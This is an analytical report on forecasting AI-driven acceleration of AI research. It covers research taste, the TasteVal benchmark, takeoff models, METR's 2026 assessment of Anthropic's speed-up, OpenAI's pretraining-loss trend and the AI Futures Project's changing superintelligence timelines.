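*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) distinguishes tactical taste, the skill of designing experiments and interpreting results, from strategic taste, the skill of choosing what to work on. Ana and Ben differ in tactical taste. Someone with better strategic taste might have dropped the project for a more valuable one.

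An automated coder would carry out a bad research plan as fast as a good one. Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a month, and five of them lead to improvements. Once the chips are always busy, faster coding can't raise the number of improvements much, but choosing experiments that succeed twice as often would raise it to ten a month. Better choices can also get around Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a job that don't get faster limit how much the whole job can speed up. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that even if writing and running experiments took half of researchers' time and never got faster, an AI that picked much better experiments could still more than double the pace of progress.

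### From automated coder to superhuman AI researcher

In the AI Futures Model, the time between these two milestones depends mainly on how much automated coding speeds up research, how much research taste AI has when it takes over coding, and how fast that taste improves. With Daniel Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, AI has about as much taste as the median researcher at an AI company by the time it speeds up coding tenfold.

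Thomas Kwa explains in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that the model assumes research taste among humans follows a lognormal distribution, in which the top researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the taste of the median one. AI moves up this distribution at a steady rate as effective compute grows, and its judgement replaces that of everyone it has overtaken. The company's taste is the average across its researchers.

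This makes progress slow at first. On those assumptions, an AI with median taste raises the company's average by about 12%, because it helps only the weaker half of the staff, and many of them only slightly. An AI that matches the top researcher raises it to about 3.4 times its original level.

Kwa doubts that a simple average is right, since the best researchers often set the direction for everyone else. He also doesn't know whether the pattern continues beyond the human range. If it does, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would find ideas about 50 times as good.

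### Surveys and early tests

Before anyone tested AI's research taste directly, forecasters relied on small surveys. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, instead of the median. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast, or 3.25 times when they counted only taste. These answers influenced several numbers in *AI 2027*.

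Tests of AI's judgement give mixed results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models pairs of AI safety research proposals and checked whether they preferred the same one as experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement between human researchers. However, Chan, Winter and colleagues cite work in which AI predicted which research ideas would succeed more accurately than experts did, at least in some situations. Agreeing with experts is a weaker test than predicting outcomes, because the experts may be wrong.

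### TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured tactical taste by its results in *TasteVal*. They created eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as curating training data and making models resist hostile prompts. In a sample task they published but didn't use, the researcher has to choose a tenth of a large pool of raw web text in nine languages to train a small model.

To separate taste from coding ability, they divided the work:

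1. The researcher, who is either a person or the model being tested, describes an experiment in words.
2. A coding agent, which is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results.
3. The researcher interprets the report and designs the next experiment.
4. This continues until the researcher has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. The final score comes from test data that the researcher never sees.

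Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and paid them to study the relevant field beforehand. The experts had the same coding agent and the same limits as the models. The best human attempt at each task became the standard for comparison.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a run with a human expert. Efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

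When measured by the quality of their results after the full 40 hours, however, models improved with a doubling time of 14.6 months and no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be true because most of the improvement in a run tends to come early. If an expert's result gets only 5% better between hour 20 and hour 40, an AI that reaches the expert's final score at hour 20 counts as twice as efficient, although it is only 5% ahead at that point. The efficiency trend is the right input for forecasting models, since they treat taste as a multiplier on compute, but that trend may exaggerate how quickly AI is learning to find things that experts would miss.

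Opus 5.5's score also doesn't mean it is a superhuman AI researcher. It beat the best of about three people on each task, not the best researcher in the world, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems. Their tasks gave quick, reliable feedback, which research at AI companies often doesn't. When they withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54. The efficiency of Opus 4.5, an older model, fell by a similar proportion, so there is no evidence that the trend is slower on messier work. However, four tasks are too few to be sure.

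The transcripts show where models still lag. The strongest human researchers measured random variation in their first experiment and ignored any later gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. Models are improving slowly at predicting results. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the models closed only half the gap between a crude guess and the best possible prediction. On the current trend, models won't close 90% of that gap until October 2030.

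Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality. It found none with a component that was new to the research literature. Most combined or tuned known methods. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so a 40-hour project on one chip may be a poor test of inventiveness.

### When research speeds itself up

Once AI does all the research, improving its software gives it better research taste, which makes each experiment more useful, but also uses up some of the easier ideas. Without more chips, progress accelerates only if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

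Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. With a fixed number of chips, effective compute grows only through software efficiency, S, so taste is proportional to Sᵐ. Putting this into Jones's model, where β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, gives:

growth rate of S ∝ Sᵐ × S^(−β) = S^(m − β)

Progress speeds up if m is larger than β and slows down if m is smaller. The AI Futures Project calls the first case a taste-only singularity, because taste alone is enough to keep progress accelerating.

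The table shows one example of each. The slower case uses the median settings from the group's December 2025 model, and the faster case differs only in m.

| | Slower case | Faster case |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.315 | 0.315 |
| m | 0.248 | 0.45 |
| Extra research needed after software efficiency doubles | 24% | 24% |
| Extra taste after software efficiency doubles | 19% | 37% |
| Change in the pace of software progress | 5% slower | 10% faster |
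| Software doublings needed to double taste | 4 | 2.2 |
| Length of each taste doubling, compared with the one before | About 20% longer | About 20% shorter |

If the first doubling of taste took six months, the fifth would take almost 13 months in the slower case and less than three in the faster one.

Research taste improved fast enough for progress to accelerate in 38% of simulations with Eli Lifland's settings. In the others, progress can still continue because companies keep adding chips and coding agents keep getting better. According to Kwa's summary, the median simulation still gets from an automated coder to superintelligence in about five years.

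TasteVal gives a much higher chance of acceleration, at least if its recent trend continues. In Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings, taste doubles about every eight points AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index. TasteVal finds that it has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their figure into the model, the chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

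They call this a naive extrapolation, and it depends heavily on the last year of data. Before December 2025, taste in TasteVal doubled only every 15.7 points, about half as fast as Kokotajlo assumed. The calculation also assumes that AI improves at choosing problems as quickly as at designing experiments, which TasteVal didn't test. Lifland saw preliminary results in August and raised his estimate of how fast taste improves by only about a tenth.

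Jaffe and Sherburn also put their figure into the economic model by Cunningham and colleagues. If AI does all the research, progress sustains itself across most of the range those economists consider plausible. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. On this model, automating coding while people still direct the research would probably not be enough to make progress self-sustaining.

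### Using software efficiency instead of taste

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* asks the same question without treating taste as a separate skill. It relies mainly on how much less compute AI has needed over time to reach the same performance. The key number is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles.

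Twice as efficient software lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But to double efficiency again, the total amount of research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). So:

length of each doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

When r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. When r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and when it is 0.8, each takes 19% more.

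Chan, Winter and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. The historical data behind these estimates are limited, though.

Kokotajlo and Lifland put r much higher in *AI 2027*, at about 4. Davidson's estimate was 2 in 2022 and had fallen to 1.2 by 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that measuring efficiency misses the most important gains, because some methods can do things that older ones couldn't do with any amount of compute. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. Davidson doubled his estimate of r to allow for new abilities, but they thought this was too little.

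The AI Futures Project prefers to model taste because making researchers better is different from adding more researchers of the same quality. That seems right, but one advantage of Davidson and Houlden's approach is that researchers have been measuring efficiency for much longer than taste.

### AI 2027's progress multipliers

*AI 2027* gave a software progress multiplier for each milestone after coding. It also estimated how long people would need to reach the next milestone without AI help or extra hardware.

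| Milestone | Software progress multiplier | Time to the next milestone, people only | Time to the next milestone, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 2 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

These are medians, and the ranges are enormous. For the 95 years, the 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million.

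The estimate of four years from coder to researcher combines several possibilities. Besides the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would need no further work, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 25% chance that it would need only new training exercises, which people could build in about two years. They gave a 30% chance that those exercises would also need much more compute, which would take about five years. The remaining 30% was for a scientific obstacle, such as AI needing far more data than a human scientist to learn something new. They guessed that overcoming it would also take about five years.

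If the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 along the way, four years of human work takes a little under five months. Including the 15% chance of no delay lowers the median to about four months. FutureSearch's forecasters gave between six and seven months.

Kokotajlo and Lifland got the multiplier of 5 by estimating the benefits of abundant coding separately and multiplying them. For example, they estimated a factor of 1.5 to 3 for being able to give the most important project all the chips for a while, and 1.2 to 2 for wasting less compute on bugs. They also reduced the estimate because copies of one AI would share the same blind spots. The result was 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

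The same method gave 417 for a superhuman AI researcher, which they rejected because it felt too high. They used surveys instead:

- Researchers who worked 30 times as fast with the same chips would make progress about 7 times as fast. This comes from a guess that a tenth of the compute would cut their speed to 40%.
- Having 30 times as many of them would multiply this by 3.
- Making them all as good as the best would multiply it by 2.5.
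- Less diversity would roughly halve it.

The result was 26. Another estimate, based on interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, gave 24, so the forecasters settled on 25. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both estimates use the same factor of 2.5 for better researchers. The superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 is also in doubt, because the method behind it gave such an implausible answer for the next milestone.

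The last two multipliers depend almost entirely on research taste. Survey respondents put the gap between median and top researchers at a factor of 3.25. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps above the best human, and 3.25² is about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. A further factor of 8 for superintelligence, which is a guess, brings it to 2,000. The 2,000 figure therefore comes largely from extrapolating eight people's opinions about their colleagues far beyond human ability.

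### From a takeoff in months to one that fizzles

Altogether, *AI 2027* gave a median of about a year from superhuman coder to superintelligence. The December 2025 model gives a much wider range. In some simulations, AI goes from superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, the intelligence explosion fizzles out, and the company needs more computing power to reach superintelligence.

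The median is slower mainly because of a new estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves, based on how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other skills. Lifland thought the model was somewhat too slow, partly because it leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. After adjusting for this, he gave a 30% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year and a 60% chance of getting there in less than three years. The question has become more urgent because Lifland and colleagues now think AI will probably reach the superhuman researcher milestone in 2027.

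One objection to the fastest scenarios is that training takes time. *AI 2027* allows only two months for the last step to superintelligence, which is less than the largest training runs can take. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoided this problem by assuming the company would mostly keep improving an existing model instead of training new ones from scratch. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, also think there may be ways around long training runs and expensive experiments. Adding retraining time to the AI Futures Model made very fast takeoffs less likely.

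Slow experiments are harder to allow for. The December 2025 model assumes that companies run short of compute for experiments, but more chips don't help when one experiment depends on the result of another. Kokotajlo said he wanted to think more about such delays. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead allowed for them by giving a 25% chance that AI would need at least six months to get from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI, however short a time the model predicted.

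Software must also reach physical limits eventually, and forecasters disagree about how far away they are. Epoch AI's GATE model assumes by default that software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as it was in early 2025. Davidson's earlier model allows a trillionfold improvement. At the current pace of about fivefold a year, software would reach the lower limit in less than six years and the higher one in about 17.

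## How much AI was speeding up AI companies in 2026

Forecasters using any of these models must estimate how much AI already speeds up research. For most of 2026, they had to rely on staff surveys, trials with outside programmers and their own guesses. On November 5, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that draws on the company's internal records.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They put in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees would have. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

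Anthropic also gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's description, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. But METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

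METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. Its researchers disagreed with each other on some points, according to the Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

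The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval assumes METR analysed the data correctly. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's index may have scored its earlier models too low, making the recent gains look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so adding those companies' models may distort the result.

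### The share due to AI, and what Anthropic redacted

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025.

The 80% applies to the increase in speed, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1, and without AI the pace would be 1.2. AI would then be making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2) as it would otherwise be. This progress multiplier covers all progress, including the part that comes from more computing power.

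Outsiders can examine the index, but they can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. According to Cotra, the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, they also cover its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore also have to trust METR's public finding that nothing obvious would stop further acceleration over the next year.

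METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not settle the matter.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If overall progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, because their labour is only one of several inputs. Cotra estimated how much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version. Her argument has three steps:

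1. Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so better software must account for the whole increase. If software used to supply half of all progress, it now has to improve three times as fast (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). If it used to supply two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
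2. Labour and experiment compute matter about equally for finding software improvements, and the amount of experiment compute hasn't jumped. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, the speed-up in software is then the square root of the speed-up in labour. Labour has to be 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, researchers need still more help just to keep up the new pace, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10.

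She calls this figure very uncertain. The next table applies the first two steps to other estimates of the acceleration, assuming AI caused all of it. The ranges depend on whether software previously accounted for two-thirds or half of progress.

| Overall progress, compared with the old rate | Software progress needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 |
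| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 |

Someone who trusts the 1.4 figure would therefore infer that researchers work about three times as fast, not ten.

The second step is also questionable. In the middle of the range in Thomas Kwa's timelines model, labour has an exponent of only about 0.21 instead of 0.5. Speeding up software 2.5-fold would then take about 80 times as much labour, far more than anyone at Anthropic has reported. Either labour matters more than Kwa assumed or something else is helping. For example, AI may help researchers choose better experiments, which gets more out of the same chips.

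Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which gives Cotra's figure of 10 some support because the staff weren't reasoning from benchmark trends. But they probably exaggerate. Scaling 12 down by the gap between speed and value in METR's survey of technical workers gives roughly 6 to 8, which is still within Cotra's range of 4 to 9 for the first two steps.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

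Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what the company's models can do, has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating that research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

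In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this estimate because its models were doing too well on its most concrete tests for the tests to register further improvements.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

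In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already met it.

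All of these positions put the acceleration near 2, and they differ partly because they use different baselines. In its August statement, Anthropic compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI at the time, while the threshold is defined relative to progress in an earlier period. METR's central guesses are about 1.7 on the first comparison and 2 on the second.

The threshold's wording can also be read in two ways. METR's 80% is enough if AI only has to be the main cause of the doubling, but not if AI has to account for all of it. The word "plausibly" also sets a low standard of proof. Cotra's reading seems more natural if progress has doubled, but if the right figure is 1.4, Anthropic is well below the threshold whatever the cause.

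### Activity, labour and progress

Companies have published many other figures about automated research, of several easily confused kinds. Some measure activity, or how much AI is used. Others measure labour, or how much of people's work AI does or how much faster they work with it. Only a few measure progress, or how fast the models improve.

| Evidence | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
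| Anthropic code that Claude writes | Over 90% (November) | Activity |
| Code merged per contributor at Anthropic | 8 times the 2021–2024 level (second quarter) | Activity |
| OpenAI agent workdays per human workday | 5.7 (November) | Activity |
| Anthropic research and development work that Claude leads | 26% (August) | Labour |
| Uplift that Anthropic's staff report | About 12 (November) | Labour |
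| Anthropic's capability index | Rising 1.9 times as fast | Progress on well-specified tasks |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Falling 7.1 times as fast | Progress in pretraining |

The activity figures are the most precise but also the least informative. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the company had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, but that doesn't mean it had gained the equivalent of 30,000 researchers.

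Anthropic rates its work on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By its own estimate, which relies on ratings from its models, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. Claude does at least large chunks under close human direction on more than 90% of the work, but the 26% is closer to what forecasters want to know.

A tenfold labour uplift is hard to get from the 26% alone. By Amdahl's law, if that work took people no time and everything else went at its old speed, research labour would be only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To reach ten, AI has to save people 90% of their time overall, so most of the gain must come from work they still direct. That is possible if directing an agent for an hour replaces a day or two of work by hand. A gain that depends on human direction also fits METR's finding that AI couldn't yet make highly significant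 contributions, fully autonomously, to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers told METR of significant "signs of life" that this could soon change.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On November 22, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i)

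A token is a word or piece of a word, N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that predicts better has a lower loss. OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, loss fell as much in the six months after February 2026 as in the three and a half years before.

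Pretraining loss is a measure of progress, but it leaves out much of what makes models useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's overall progress before 2026 was therefore much faster than its loss showed, so the sevenfold change exaggerates how much that progress has sped up since.

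The measurement may also be unreliable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. The test set was small, and the researcher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. The token change came almost two years before the break, so it can't easily explain why loss fell faster in 2026.

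A simpler explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it fixed the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and then train larger models on chips it already had. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the first of the new models as two years of research coming to fruition. If so, the slow years were the anomaly, and loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

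gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks it should be the default explanation. That seems right for now, because the record shows that loss fell faster, not why. Anthropic has since published its own curve, in which loss also falls over time, with an article by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Comparable records from more companies would help, since a backlog at OpenAI shouldn't produce the same break elsewhere.

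### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

Anthropic's index could also have risen faster for reasons that have little to do with automated research, such as model size. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the earlier trend in April. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) suggests that Anthropic may have trained it with an unusually large amount of compute, since leaked information described a new tier of larger models. If so, the jump might be temporary.

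METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and was confident that faster growth in compute didn't explain the acceleration. Models after Mythos Preview also make a single jump less likely. Mowshowitz writes that the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out a one-off step at Mythos with no other change in pace, though a reader could still argue for one from the public models alone. Model size may still account for part of the rise. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fits the data quite well.

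New training methods are a more serious alternative explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread started in 2024, the user nostalgebraist compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores on the public Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it trains with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. Each company has sped up only once, and nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up because agents weren't good enough then. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

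Epoch AI found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models, so the method could account for an acceleration of this size. OpenAI's scores also count against METR's explanation. OpenAI uses agents heavily too, so if agents had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, OpenAI's scores should probably have sped up a second time. They don't appear to have, though nostalgebraist acknowledges that the data are sparse and noisy.

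METR, however, saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. It also thinks other factors contributed in late 2025, so both explanations could be partly right. New training methods could have started the acceleration, and AI assistance could have sustained it as the easy gains ran out. Without the redacted evidence, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

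Benchmark tuning is the hardest explanation to rule out from public data. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores there relative to independent tests. METR itself warned that the acceleration might be confined to well-specified tasks. Companies can build training exercises most easily for those tasks, so scores on them could rise twice as fast while performance on messier work improved at its old pace.

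Future scores may distinguish between some of these explanations. If Anthropic got a one-time benefit from reinforcement learning, its index should keep rising in a straight line at the new rate, or slow down. If the index steepens again without extra compute, that would be good evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. But a straight line wouldn't refute METR, because as ideas get harder to find, AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at twice its old pace.

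## How the forecasts have changed and how they have scored

On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier by a year or more. The group had moved its dates later during 2025, then earlier twice in 2026 before this change.

The table gives medians for Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who have made forecasts throughout. The group's main milestone changed from the superhuman coder (SC) to the automated coder (AC), then to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), so only dates for the same milestone are comparable. The figures for April 2025 and January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

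| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Assumes no deliberate slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | – | 2030 | Unclear |
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 | Unclear |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | Unclear |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 | Unclear |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Unclear |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Unclear |
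| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | Yes |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | – | Yes |
| November 2026 | SAR | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 | Yes |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | 35–65% before 2028 | Yes |

The last column changes in August because the AI Futures Project realised it had never settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its documentation implied that they did, but some authors were assuming that they didn't. Since then, every date has assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. That change alone would make the date earlier for an author who had been allowing for a slowdown.

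### Why the dates moved later, then earlier

In December 2025 the group replaced the model behind *AI 2027*. With Lifland's median settings, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one put it in December 2031. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) accounts for the five years roughly as follows:

- Two years came from expecting less help from AI before the milestone.
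- One year came from including experiment compute.
- One year came from expecting slower growth in computing power and staff.
- One year came from new estimates for other inputs. About 0.6 years of this was because time horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than expected.

Most of the delay in the model's forecast came from a different view of how AI research works, and little came from AI progress falling short of expectations. Lifland's forecast moved much less than the model's because he had distrusted the old model and had already forecast a superhuman coder for 2030.

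Kokotajlo did delay his forecast, but when several newspapers, including The Guardian and The Independent, reported this in January, they exaggerated the change by comparing the most likely year in *AI 2027* with a median from the new model. They also attributed to him a date that the model's website had calculated from Lifland's settings.

The April 2026 move was mostly a response to evidence. METR had revised its tasks and tested new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and found that time horizons were still growing at the fast rate seen since 2024. Kokotajlo and colleagues had been using a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo shortened to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, based on his impression of Opus 4.6 rather than a measurement. At four months per doubling, a steady trend would reach the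 lower threshold about six months sooner.

In August the group added the uplift and revenue methods, and the dates moved about another half year earlier. The model's estimate was a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. Brendan Halstead, forecasting for the first time, thought this was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

### The November forecast

Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's estimates that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the group's reconstruction of the trend in *AI 2027* doesn't reach 1.7 until about April 2027. That would put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario.

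Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the group's August model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November.

The authors then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | What it uses | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of AI progress, extended until AI's taste matches that of the best researchers | July or September 2027 |
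| Uplift per index point | The growing amount of research uplift that comes with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does, and how independently | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Employees' reports of how much faster they work | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A software intelligence explosion that reaches superintelligence in about a year | Sometime in 2027 |
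| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The research taste method gives July, or September when it allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The uplift-per-point method gives December if staff surveys are accurate, and July if AI provided no meaningful help a year earlier.

The taste, automation and labour methods leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more research, which probably makes their dates too late. But the labour method relies on employees who probably exaggerate. The methods are also not fully independent, since much of their evidence comes from Anthropic.

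For the filtered forecast, the group kept its old model and settings but used only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. Half of these simulations reached a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. In the typical one, AI had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later because the remaining simulations had slower growth.

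This is a reasonable way to use new information if the model is basically right. But the remaining simulations were very improbable under the model, and when something that improbable happens, it is a reason to doubt the model. The February 2027 date depends more than any of the others on this model, which had just failed.

The 1.7 could also be wrong. METR wouldn't have been surprised if progress had sped up only 1.3-fold. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, as METR guessed, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.2 (1.3 / 1.06), which would have been much more likely under the August model. Tadepalli had written an explainer largely endorsing METR's findings, but in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he is less comfortable with them and thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. If so, AI's share is smaller than METR guessed.

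Lifland and colleagues considered whether wrong settings or missing features explained the error, but came to no firm conclusion. One of the main causes they suspected was how the model treats coding as AI approaches the automated coder milestone. Halstead had noticed two other possible problems in August. The model didn't properly account for a rumoured backlog of pretraining improvements, which might make progress unusually fast in 2026. It also didn't use research taste to predict the coding milestone, although early results suggested that Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers.

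Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should have moved to earlier dates, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of these revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress for months.

### Grading AI 2027

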